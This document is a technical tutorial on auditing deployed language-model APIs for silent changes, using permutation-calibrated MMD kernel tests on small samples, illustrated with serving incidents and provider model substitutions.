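# Detecting drift in deployed AI models with permutation-calibrated kernel tests on small audit samples

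## What a drift alarm compares, and what counts as a false alarm

Detecting drift in a deployed AI model means checking whether it still behaves as it did when an auditor examined it. The auditor keeps outputs from the examination, collects new ones later, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The check matters because most people use large language models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer, and the operator can change what runs behind it without telling anyone. The operator may install a new version or a compressed copy that costs less to run, or add a hidden instruction. Server malfunctions sometimes change the outputs too.

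Servers malfunctioned in this way at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in August and September 2025. On August 5, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer inputs. The error initially affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in load balancing (how traffic is spread across machines) made it far more common, and the share reached 16% on August 31. Two other faults had appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler bug, could drop the most probable next token (a word or word fragment) from consideration. This timeline comes from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), dates the end of the routing error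 to September 4.

Anthropic was running evaluations throughout that period, but they didn't detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said detailed user reports helped it find the bugs. An outside auditor would probably have struggled too. If the service had routed each prompt separately, an auditor sending 250 prompts in mid-August would have received about two misrouted answers on average, with a 13% chance of receiving none. At the peak rate, the auditor would have received about forty. Detection would also have depended on which platform the auditor sampled, since the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

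Other changes have been deliberate on someone's part. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok on the platform X ran with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. After the May incident, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

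### Two samples and one question

In all these cases, the auditor needs to test whether two samples came from the same distribution. The reference sample consists of outputs from the model version that was audited or from its published weights. The current sample consists of outputs from the deployed model at the time of the check.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the question precisely. The auditor picks a prompt x at random from a list, with probabilities π(x). The reference model returns the answer y with probability P(y | x), and the deployed model returns it with probability Q(y | x). The two are equal, for the purposes of the audit, if

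π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x)

for every pair of prompt and answer. Chance enters because language models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt on different occasions. Two samples from an unchanged model will practically never match. The auditor has to judge whether they differ too much.

This question covers more than a benchmark score does. A model can keep its score on a multiple-choice test while its longer answers change in tone, length or content. Benchmark audits also tend to use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, and Gao and colleagues point out that such a test compares only the peaks of the two distributions. The question still covers only the prompts on the auditor's list, so a model that changed on medical questions alone could pass an audit whose prompts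 are all Wikipedia extracts.

The current sample also has to come from the product that people use. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code and related products. It lowered the default for how long the model reasons, added a faulty memory-saving feature, and instructed the model to write shorter answers. Users complained of worse results, but the company's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the API did not change. An auditor who sampled the API would have correctly found no drift there but missed the changes to the product. A service may also answer some requests with a different model from the one named. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent organizations tested Claude Fable 5 in 2026 and the service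 passed some of their prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

### Where the reference comes from

For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the auditor can run the published weights on a local machine. This is the easiest case, because the auditor can make the reference sample as large as the hardware allows and enlarge it at any time. Comparing this sample with a provider's outputs tests whether the provider serves the model it advertises. Gao and colleagues used this comparison to check 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. However, the local machine has its own software and numerical precision, so a difference may originate on the auditor's side.

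Nobody outside the vendor can run a closed model locally. To check resellers of such models, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the vendor's official API as the reference and takes the current sample from the reseller's endpoint. This comparison can expose a reseller who swaps in a cheaper model, but not a change by the vendor if the reseller passes requests on faithfully, because both samples then change together.

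To detect that a vendor has changed a model, the auditor needs an earlier snapshot of the same endpoint. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work into an initialization stage, in which the auditor records the model's behavior, and a detection stage, in which the auditor looks for a change. A snapshot works for any model, open or closed, but the auditor must take it before the change. Once the vendor has replaced the model, the auditor can't enlarge the reference sample. A snapshot also can't show whether the endpoint served the advertised model in the first place.

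Operators can also use their own past production logs as a baseline. Comparing runtime data with a baseline is common in industry, though the evidence that it works is thin. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources on the subject. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

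Outputs are solicited if the auditor chose and sent the prompts, and logged if they come from ordinary use, where the auditor controlled neither the prompts nor their timing. With solicited outputs, the auditor can give both models the same prompts, so π is the same on both sides of the equation and any real difference must come from the answers. With logged outputs, the prompt distribution can change from π in the old period to π′ in the new one, so π(x) P(y | x) can differ from π′(x) Q(y | x) even when P and Q are identical. If students return in September and ask for help with essays, the log fills with essays, and a test on the outputs will report a change in the model even though the model is the same.

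Logged outputs require no extra queries and reflect what people actually ask, and a provider cannot give them special treatment by recognizing an auditor's prompts. But few people are allowed to read them. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to user conversations during the 2025 faults, which slowed the diagnosis.

### The two errors, in numbers

Suppose the auditor knows from thousands of trials that the audited model declined to answer a certain prompt 10% of the time. The auditor now sends the prompt to the deployed model 20 times and will raise an alarm if the model declines five or more times.

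The null hypothesis is that reference and current outputs come from the same distribution, so the deployed model still refuses 10% of the time. If that is true, the model will refuse twice in 20 trials on average, but there is a 4.3% probability that it will refuse five or more times by chance. This probability is the rule's false-alarm rate, also called the type I error rate. The auditor decides beforehand on the largest false-alarm rate to accept, which is called the level, written α, and is usually 0.05. An alarm at five or more refusals meets this level, but an alarm at four or more would not, since its false-alarm rate is 13.3%.

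Suppose the model refuses six times. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, that is the probability of six or more refusals, which is 1.1%. A test at level 0.05 raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which would also depend on how often providers change their models.

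Power is the probability that the test signals drift when a given change has occurred. If the model now declines 30% of the time, the rule of five refusals has a power of 76%. If the rate has only doubled, to 20%, the power is 37%. Using 100 trials and an alarm at 16 refusals raises the power against the same doubling to 87%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%.

All these figures assume that the outputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same fixed distribution and is unaffected by earlier draws. Real services can break this assumption. The faulty routing of 2025 was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server, so bad answers came in runs.

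A drift alarm is false only if the distribution of outputs has not changed, which is a stricter definition than the everyday one. The null hypothesis concerns that distribution, not the model's weights or anyone's honesty. Wang and colleagues note that providers often add their own system prompts, which alter the wording of answers while the model stays the same, and that tests on text then "falsely accuse honest providers" of substituting another model. The alarm in such a case is statistically correct even though the accusation is wrong, because the outputs did change, and no adjustment of the threshold for chance variation will prevent it.

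### What each error costs

Accusations that a provider has secretly degraded a model can spread quickly on weak evidence. In April 2026, BridgeMind AI reported a 98% increase in invented answers from Claude Opus 4.6 on its hallucination benchmark and concluded that Anthropic had quietly downgraded the model. Critics found that the two runs had used test sets of different sizes, and that scores had barely changed on the tasks common to both (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). Such false alarms harm honest providers and make later alarms easier to dismiss.

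Chauvin and colleagues (2025) observe that regulators assess a model once and then assume the API will keep serving it. If the model changes and the alarm misses it, people will go on applying the audit's findings to a model the auditor never examined.

Auditors can choose how to trade false alarms against misses. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) try to minimize the sum of the two error probabilities, which counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Gao and colleagues cap the false-alarm rate at α and then try to maximize power. The cap suits an auditor who has to defend an accusation in public, but a small sample then lowers power instead of raising the false-alarm rate.

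### Why the samples are small

Query fees are the most obvious constraint, though they are modest for short answers. Gao and colleagues spent less than $1 on each audit. Chauvin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that one test of that type takes about 29,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, which costs roughly 33 cents at the prices they assume for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fees add up with repetition, since sampling a single endpoint hourly would cost about $146 a year and there are hundreds of models to watch. The estimate also assumes answers of at most 50 tokens, and output fees grow in proportion to length.

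Time and access, as well as fees, can limit sample size. Providers cap the number of requests an account may send, so a large sample can take days to collect, and the model may change in the meantime. An outside evaluator may have access only briefly before a release. Some properties need human judgment, and at ten minutes per answer, grading 200 answers takes more than 33 hours. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are even slower to sample, because a single run may last an hour and yield one data point. Under such conditions, thirty outputs can be a reasonable sample.

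Careless thresholds do the most harm on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records in which nothing changed. One popular detector, the population stability index, compares histograms and raises an alarm above a fixed value, commonly 0.2. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on 29 days with 100. A kernel test with a threshold set by reshuffling the data averaged fewer than one false alarm a month at both sizes. But when Singh shifted the ages in the records, the same kernel test, on default settings, detected almost none of the shifts.

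This kind of reshuffling, called permutation, guarantees a false-alarm rate at or below α at any sample size. The auditor does not need a model of language or any knowledge of how the outputs are distributed. The proof assumes only that the pooled outputs are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Outputs that are i.i.d. are exchangeable, but answers that arrive in runs, as they did from Anthropic's misrouted servers, may not be. The guarantee does not cover power, so with 20 outputs and a subtle change, a valid test may raise an alarm hardly more often than it would if the model had not changed.

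## Measuring the difference: maximum mean discrepancy and the choice of kernel

Permutation can calibrate almost any measure of the difference between two samples, so the choice of measure largely determines which changes the auditor can detect. Comparing average answer lengths would miss a model whose answers have become worse without changing in average length. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole outputs, using a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two outputs are. If the model has not changed, two outputs from the same sample should be about as similar, on average, as a reference output and a current output. If it has changed, outputs from the same sample should be more similar on average.

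### From similarity to distance

Let X and X′ be independent outputs of the reference model, with distribution P, and let Y and Y′ be independent outputs of the current model, with distribution Q. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared MMD as

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

where E denotes the average over all the outputs the models could produce. The first two terms measure similarity within each distribution, and the last subtracts twice the similarity between them.

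To see why this is a squared distance, represent each output x by a list of numbers, its features φ(x). Choose the features so that multiplying the lists of two outputs entry by entry and adding the products gives k(x, y). Such a list may be infinitely long, but it exists for every positive definite function, and only these functions count as kernels. Averaging the features over each distribution gives two points, μP and μQ. The MMD is the distance between them, and its square expands in the usual way:

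‖μP − μQ‖² = μP·μP + μQ·μQ − 2 μP·μQ

Because X and X′ are independent, μP·μP equals E[k(X, X′)]. The other two products give the other two terms in the same way.

The "maximum" in MMD comes from an equivalent definition. Each kernel defines a class of scoring rules for outputs, and the MMD is the largest gap between the average reference score and the average current score that any rule in the class can produce. Up to a constant, the best rule scores an output by its average similarity to reference outputs minus its average similarity to current ones. Gretton and colleagues call this rule the witness function. After an alarm, an auditor can rank the outputs by their witness function scores and read those at the two extremes to find out what changed.

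### A worked example with two tools

In practice the auditor has m reference outputs, x₁ to xₘ, and n current outputs, y₁ to yₙ, and replaces each expected similarity with an average over pairs. The biased estimate includes the comparison of each output with itself:

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The unbiased estimate leaves those comparisons out of the first two sums, which then run only over pairs with i ≠ j, and divides the sums by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead.

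Suppose an agent can complete a task with tool A or tool B. In the reference sample it chose A, A, A, B, and in the current sample A, B, B, B. The kernel is 1 if two choices match and 0 otherwise. The reference sample has 16 ordered pairs, counting each choice paired with itself, and 10 of them match, for an average similarity of 0.625. The current sample has the same average. Between the samples, 6 of the 16 pairs match, for an average of 0.375. The biased estimate is therefore 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.5. Without the self-comparisons, 6 of the remaining 12 pairs match in each sample, and the unbiased estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25.

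The two estimates differ because the biased one also compares each output with itself, which inflates the similarity within each sample. If the agent had always had a 50% chance of choosing A, the true distance would be zero, but the biased estimate would still average 0.25 with four choices per sample and 0.01 with 100. The unbiased estimate would average zero at both sample sizes, but individual values can be negative. For example, it would be −0.25 if both samples were A, A, A, B.

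When the samples are the same size, a permutation test gives the same result with either estimate. Relabeling the eight outputs doesn't change the total similarity over all pairs, so both estimates rise and fall with the within-sample part of that total. With unequal samples, the two estimates can give different results. Anyone comparing published values should also check whether they are squared, since Gao and colleagues use MMD to mean the squared distance.

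### Characteristic kernels and small samples

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The polynomial kernel of degree two, an example from Gretton and colleagues, lacks this property. Its MMD is zero whenever two distributions have the same mean and variance, even if extreme values are more common in one. The Gaussian kernel on vectors is characteristic, and so is the exact-match kernel from the tool example on any finite set of outputs.

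With a characteristic kernel, every change in the distribution gives a positive distance, and a large enough sample will reveal it, but an auditor with 30 outputs can't count on this. Gretton and colleagues show that no test, with any kernel, can guarantee power at a fixed sample size against every possible change. To apply their argument to an audit, suppose a provider sends one prompt to the original model 900 times, stores the answers, and then responds to that prompt with a stored answer chosen at random. The distribution has changed, since the service can now produce at most 900 different answers. But if the auditor collects 30 answers, there is a 61% chance that they all come from different places in the store, in which case they are 30 independent answers from the original model. At level 0.05, no test could detect this change more than about 42% of the time, averaged over the stores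 the provider might have built. With 90,000 stored answers, the limit would be about 5.5%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

Changes of this sort are contrived, but MMD can also miss more ordinary ones. Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022), in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, write the squared MMD as a weighted sum. Each term measures how much P and Q differ in one pattern of variation, and the weights shrink toward zero as the patterns become finer. A broad change of topic can therefore produce a large distance, while a subtle redistribution among similar answers produces a tiny one that chance variation in a small sample easily hides. They reweight the terms to correct this. Computing the reweighted statistic can take time proportional to the cube of the sample size, rather than the square as for plain MMD, but the extra time is minor with thirty outputs.

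Song (2026) writes in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that a characteristic kernel "guarantees identification, not power." Power depends on how large the distance is relative to its sampling variability. A kernel that cannot detect some changes can therefore have more power than a characteristic one to detect the changes that providers make.

### Kernels for text and tool calls

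Most audits use more than one prompt, and comparing an answer about medieval France with one about baking makes little sense. Gao and colleagues therefore set the kernel to zero unless both answers come from the same prompt. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test compares each answer with nine others in its own sample and ten in the other sample. The squared MMD is then a sum of distances, one per prompt, each multiplied by the square of that prompt's probability.

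The auditor still has to decide what makes two answers to the same prompt similar. The table scores three short answers against "I can help" using three of the kernels that Gao and colleagues tested. Each word is one token, and shorter answers are padded with a blank to a length of four.

| Answer | Exact match | All substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can help | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| I can assist | 0 | 3 | 3 |
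| Yes I can help | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The exact-match kernel counts two answers as similar only if they are identical. With this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between each answer's probabilities under P and Q. The kernel works well when answers repeat often, as with yes-or-no questions. A small sample of longer answers may contain no repeats. In that case, the statistic has the same value however the auditor shuffles the labels, so the test cannot detect drift.

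Even with few possible answers, exact match gives little weight to rare ones. A rise in an answer's share from 1% to 5% adds as much to the squared MMD as a rise from 50% to 54%. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by the expected share, so it weights the first rise fifty times as heavily as the second. Gretton and colleagues note that this statistic is optimal for the related problem of comparing one sample with a known distribution. An auditor who worries mainly about a rare but dangerous answer may do better with chi-squared.

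The all-substrings kernel compares two answers by the runs of consecutive tokens they share. For each run, it multiplies the number of times the run occurs in one answer by the number of times it occurs in the other, then adds up these products. "Yes I can help" contains all six runs in "I can help", so adding "Yes" does not lower the score. The kernel is characteristic and can detect shared phrases wherever they appear. However, because it multiplies counts, long or repetitive answers can dominate the result unless the auditor normalizes the scores. It is also so slow that Gao and colleagues had to cut the number of simulations behind each of its power estimates from 100 to 20.

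The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. An extra word at the start shifts every later token, so "Yes I can help" scores zero against "I can help". If a provider instructed the model to begin every answer with a greeting, the distance would therefore be very large. The kernel also responds to changes in length, because it counts matches between the blanks that pad shorter answers.

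The Hamming kernel's squared MMD adds up the squared differences in token frequencies at each position and ignores how the tokens combine. Suppose a model used to answer "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, unsafe" the other half, and now answers "Yes, unsafe" and "No, safe" equally often. The word frequencies at each position are unchanged, so the squared MMD is zero, although every answer now contradicts itself. The exact-match kernel would give a squared MMD of 1. The Hamming kernel is therefore not characteristic, but Gao and colleagues found it the most powerful of their kernels against most of the alterations they tried, because even a small sample gives usable estimates of token frequencies at each position.

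Commercial APIs often return text without the underlying tokens, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so an auditor may have to compare answers character by character. This makes the Hamming kernel more fragile, because replacing one early word with a longer one shifts all later characters out of alignment. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. It tolerates shifts but had less power than the Hamming kernel, probably because its formula is exp(−distance). Ten edits reduce the score to 0.00005, so for long answers the kernel works almost like exact match.

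An auditor can also compare answers by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The Gaussian kernel scores two vectors a and b as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. If σ is very small, nearly every pair of different answers scores close to 0, and the kernel again behaves like exact match. If σ is very large, the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two mean vectors divided by σ², so the test responds only to a shift in the average answer. It would then miss a model whose answers had become less varied around the same average.

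The usual compromise, the median rule, sets σ to the median distance between pairs in the pooled sample. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, applied this rule to embeddings of scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Most of the tests they compared, including MMD, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. But abstracts by people and GPT-4 differ far more than the outputs of a model and its compressed copy are likely to. On synthetic data with 250 points per sample, MMD was among the best at detecting a shift in the mean, but a nearest-neighbor statistic beat it when only the spread changed.

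The median can also be the wrong scale when an audit has many prompts. Most pairs in the pool are then answers to different prompts, so the median mainly reflects the distance between topics. The resulting bandwidth may be much too wide to detect a change in how the model answers any one prompt. An auditor who compares answers only within prompts should calculate the median within prompts too.

For agents, the auditor can ignore the text and record only which tool the model calls. Wang and colleagues present the model with 20 situations, each offering several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. They shuffle the order of the tools so a preference for the first option does not affect the result. The kernel is 1 if two outputs come from the same situation and name the same tool, and 0 otherwise. Missing and malformed calls count as separate outcomes.

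This is the AAAB and ABBB example on a larger scale, and the statistic is again the biased estimate. Each situation has only about four to six possible outcomes, so outcomes repeat often and exact match works well. The total is a sum over situations, so the auditor can see which situations contributed most. But the test can't detect changes in the wording of answers or in what the agent writes in the email after choosing Gmail.

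### When the features discard the change

Song calls the form in which observations enter a test a representation. Recording only the tool's name is one example. A representation can be written as a fixed rule R that turns each output X into a feature, such as the tool's name or whether the answer passed a check. Song proves a result called representation blindness, which states that if R(X) has the same distribution before and after a change, no test based only on these features has power above α against that change.

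The outputs are independent and R treats each one separately, so the features are also independent. Each feature has the same distribution as before, so the joint distribution of the features is the same as it would have been without any change. The probability of an alarm is therefore the false-alarm rate, which is at most α. Song states the result for a sequence that may change at an unknown time, but the same reasoning applies to two samples. Neither a larger sample nor a characteristic kernel helps if the auditor applies the kernel after R has discarded the relevant information.

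A pass-or-fail score can discard a lot of information in this way. Gao and colleagues used programming tasks to compare Perplexity's version of Llama 3.1 8B with a copy compressed to 4 bits. Both had low accuracy, so their scores differed little, but the Hamming distance was large because Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code and the compressed copy wrote nonsense. Embeddings can also hide changes. If an embedding model reads only the first 512 tokens, two answers that diverge only after that point get the same vector.

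The Hamming kernel's failure on "Yes, unsafe" is less severe because its features still identify each answer completely, and the information is lost only when the auditor averages them. The auditor can therefore detect the change by applying another kernel to the same outputs. An auditor who has stored only pass-or-fail scores can't do this, which is a good reason to keep the full text of every output.

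Auditors sometimes discard information on purpose. Wang and colleagues, for example, ignore wording so that a provider's system prompt is less likely to trigger an alarm.

### Combining and learning kernels

An auditor rarely knows what kind of change to expect, and so may want to try several kernels. Reporting only the smallest p-value inflates the false-alarm rate. Five independent tests at level 0.05 would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, runs each of the five tests at level 0.01. This keeps the overall rate at or below 0.05, but it is often stricter than necessary because kernels applied to the same outputs tend to give similar results.

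MMDAgg, described in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2021), reduces this waste. It calculates the MMD with each kernel in a collection, such as Gaussian kernels with a range of bandwidths. One set of reshuffled samples is used to find a threshold for each kernel, and the test raises an alarm if any kernel's MMD exceeds its threshold. A separate set is used to estimate how often this would happen by chance. The method then adjusts all the thresholds together to bring the combined false-alarm rate as close to α as possible without exceeding it. When the kernels largely agree, each threshold is lower than it would be under Bonferroni's correction. The limit on false alarms holds at any sample size, and the procedure requires more computing time but no extra outputs.

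*MMD-Fuse* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) instead merges the values from all the kernels into a single statistic, which needs only one threshold. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton) later extended aggregation to other measures of difference, including one suited to checking whether a model still retains data that its developer tried to remove. None of these methods has replaced the others, and *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) still uses MMDAgg, MMD-Fuse and single kernels with the median rule as benchmarks. A combined test will also miss a change if every kernel in its collection is insensitive to it.

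Another approach is to learn the kernel from data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network to extract features and apply a simple kernel to them. For two samples of size n, where n is large, the power of an MMD test is approximately

Φ(√n · MMD²/σ₁ − r/(√n · σ₁))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ₁ measures the sampling variability of the estimate when the models differ, and r is the alarm threshold for n times the estimated MMD². As n grows, the first term dominates, so Liu and colleagues train the network to maximize MMD²/σ₁. In one of their test problems, both distributions have nine clusters in the same places, and only the shapes of the clusters differ. A Gaussian kernel measures distance the same way everywhere and needs many points to detect the difference. The learned kernel adapts to each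 cluster and had higher power.

A closely related method trains a classifier to tell reference outputs from current ones. Liu and colleagues show that the amount by which the classifier's accuracy differs from one half is an MMD, for a kernel that uses only its yes-or-no predictions. This kernel treats confident predictions and near guesses alike, which adds noise, and their learned kernels performed better.

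An auditor can't simply train a kernel and test with it on the same outputs. A flexible kernel will find some difference between any two samples, even from an unchanged model, and an ordinary permutation threshold does not account for that search. The standard solution is to train on one part of each sample and test on the rest, but this weakens a small audit. In the earlier example, an auditor who sent a prompt 20 times had 76% power to detect a rise in refusals from 10% to 30%. With only ten trials left for the test, the auditor would need at least four refusals to raise an alarm and stay within the 0.05 level, and the power would drop to 35%. The kernel also overfits when it is trained on too few examples, as *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) points out.

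Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, avoid splitting the data by calculating a threshold that accounts for how the kernel was selected. In their experiments, this gave the test more power than splitting in any proportion.

An auditor with access to the model's weights can also make altered versions of the model, for example by compressing it or adding a system prompt, and train the kernel to distinguish their outputs from those of the original. This uses none of the audit sample, and the test remains valid because the training data are independent of the outputs being tested. The test's power depends on how well the auditor anticipated the change. Liu and colleagues warn that a kernel trained on a substitute task works only if the features it learned also distinguish the two distributions being tested. A kernel trained on compressed models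 may therefore be of little use for detecting a hidden instruction.

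## Setting the threshold by permutation

When the agent in the earlier example chose tools A, A, A, B in the reference sample and A, B, B, B in the current one, the squared MMD was 0.5. The auditor can't tell from that number alone whether the agent has changed, because the values to expect from an unchanged agent depend on the kernel, the sample sizes and how varied the outputs are. A permutation test estimates those values from the observed outputs. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "reference" and "current" among the eight outputs and counts how often the shuffled labels give a distance at least as large as the true labels do.

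### The procedure

With m reference outputs and n current outputs, the test has five steps:

1. Pool the m + n outputs and compute the statistic with the true labels. Call this value T₀.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that m outputs chosen at random count as reference and the other n as current. Compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled values, T₁ to T_B.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T₀, and compute p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).
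5. Raise an alarm if p ≤ α.

Giacofci, Meynaoui and Podgorny (2026), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*, describe the same rule for the MMD using a threshold, the (1 − α) quantile of T₀ and the B shuffled values together. With 999 shuffles and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest of the 1,000 values, so the auditor raises an alarm if T₀ is among the largest 50.

With eight outputs, the auditor can try all 70 ways of choosing which four count as reference, instead of shuffling at random. The pool contains four As and four Bs, and the distance depends only on how the As are divided between the two sides. In 36 labelings, each side gets two As and the squared MMD is 0. In 32, one side gets three As, as in the real data, and the squared MMD is 0.5. In the other two, one side gets all four As and the squared MMD is 2. The p-value is the share of labelings with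 a squared MMD at least as large as the one observed, which is 34/70, or about 0.49. An unchanged agent that produced these eight choices would show a difference this large about half the time.

Even if the agent had chosen A four times before and B four times now, p would be 2/70, or about 0.029. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) describes an experiment from 1935 with similar numbers. The statistician Ronald Fisher prepared eight cups of tea, four with the milk poured first, and asked a colleague who claimed to taste the difference to sort them. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk poured first, so a guesser would get them all right with probability 1/70. The auditor's p-value is twice as large because swapping the "before" and "now" labels leaves the MMD unchanged, so two of the 70 splits give a distance as large as the one observed.

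### Why the false-alarm rate stays at or below α

The pooled outputs Z₁, …, Z_N are exchangeable if, for every reordering π, the list Z_π(1), …, Z_π(N) has the same joint distribution as the original list. Exchangeable outputs need not be independent. For example, if an operator picks one of two configurations at random each morning, the answers from one day are exchangeable, even though each answer gives information about the others. But if the auditor collects the reference sample on Monday and the current sample on Tuesday, the pool is not exchangeable, because answers from the same day resemble each other more than answers from different days.

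Suppose first that the auditor tries all M possible labelings. Under the null hypothesis, once the outputs in the pool are known, each labeling is equally likely to be the true one, so T₀ is equally likely to be any of the M values of the test statistic. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as T₀. At most αM of the values can have a p-value of α or less, so the probability that T₀ is one of them is at most α. As Ritzwoller and colleagues point out, the data can be of any kind, so the proof covers sentences, tool calls and vectors.

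When the auditor uses B random shuffles, the proof needs one more step, an imagined random reordering of the pooled outputs before the test begins. Under the null hypothesis, the reordered pool has the same distribution as the original, so the reordering doesn't change the probability of an alarm. After the reordering, the "true" labeling is random, drawn in the same way as the B shuffled labelings. The B + 1 statistics are therefore exchangeable, and T₀ is equally likely to take any rank among them. An alarm requires T₀ to be among the largest α(B + 1) values, which happens with probability at most α, and ties can only make p larger.

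Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, give short proofs of both results and show that they require the permutations to form a group. This means the set must contain the original order, a permutation that undoes each one in the set, and the result of applying any two in succession. The set of all permutations is a group, and so are some smaller sets, but a plausible selection may not be. For example, some researchers have used only "balanced" permutations, which fill each new sample with equal numbers from the two original samples. These do not form a group, and tests based on them raise too many false alarms because the balancing cancels any chance difference between the original samples, so the shuffled values tend to be too small.

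An auditor who can run the reference model could instead simulate the null hypothesis by repeatedly drawing two fresh samples from the model and recording the distance between them. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for most of their tests. With 250 outputs per sample, fresh data would take 500,000 outputs, so they resampled from a stored collection that held 15,000 answers per prompt for the full-precision models. Permutation needs no outputs beyond the audit itself, and it is the only choice when the reference is a snapshot of a model that no longer exists. Gao and colleagues suspected that permutation might reduce power somewhat, but they found similar power when they repeated their tests with it on two models. This check was rough because each power estimate came from only 20 simulated audits.

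### Why the formula adds one

Leaving out the ones gives count/B, the share of shuffled values that reach T₀. This is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that the auditor would get from all possible labelings, but it is sometimes too low and can be zero. A true permutation p-value is never zero, because the true labeling is always one of the possibilities.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate the damage. If there are no ties, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B under the null hypothesis. An auditor who raises an alarm when count/B ≤ α therefore has a false-alarm rate of

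(⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1)

where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. With 100 shuffles and α = 0.05, the rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%. These errors are small, but at α = 0.001 with 100 shuffles, the rate is 1/101, about ten times the level the auditor set. Making α even stricter doesn't help, because an estimate of zero passes any threshold.

This matters most to people who run many tests, each at a strict level. Phipson and Smyth give a genomics example in which 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them. An auditor who checks 1,000 unchanged endpoints with 1,000 shuffles each should likewise expect about one zero per round. Adding the ones removes these false alarms, but p can then never be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so the auditor needs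 at least 999 shuffles to test at level 0.001.

The uncorrected formula is common in work on API auditing. In their 2025 paper on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues give a p-value formula that divides the count by B. They raise an alarm only when p is strictly below α, which compensates for the missing 1s when αB is a whole number. With 100 shuffles and α = 0.05, only counts from 0 to 4 trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 5/101. At α = 0.001 the strict inequality makes no difference, and the rate is again 1/101. This doesn't affect their published results on log-probability tracking, because they measured detection from the statistics themselves, but anyone who copies the formula should add the 1s. Gao and colleagues also omit them. Wang and colleagues take their threshold from the 1,000 shuffled values without the observed one, which can raise the false-alarm rate from 5%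 to about 5.1%.

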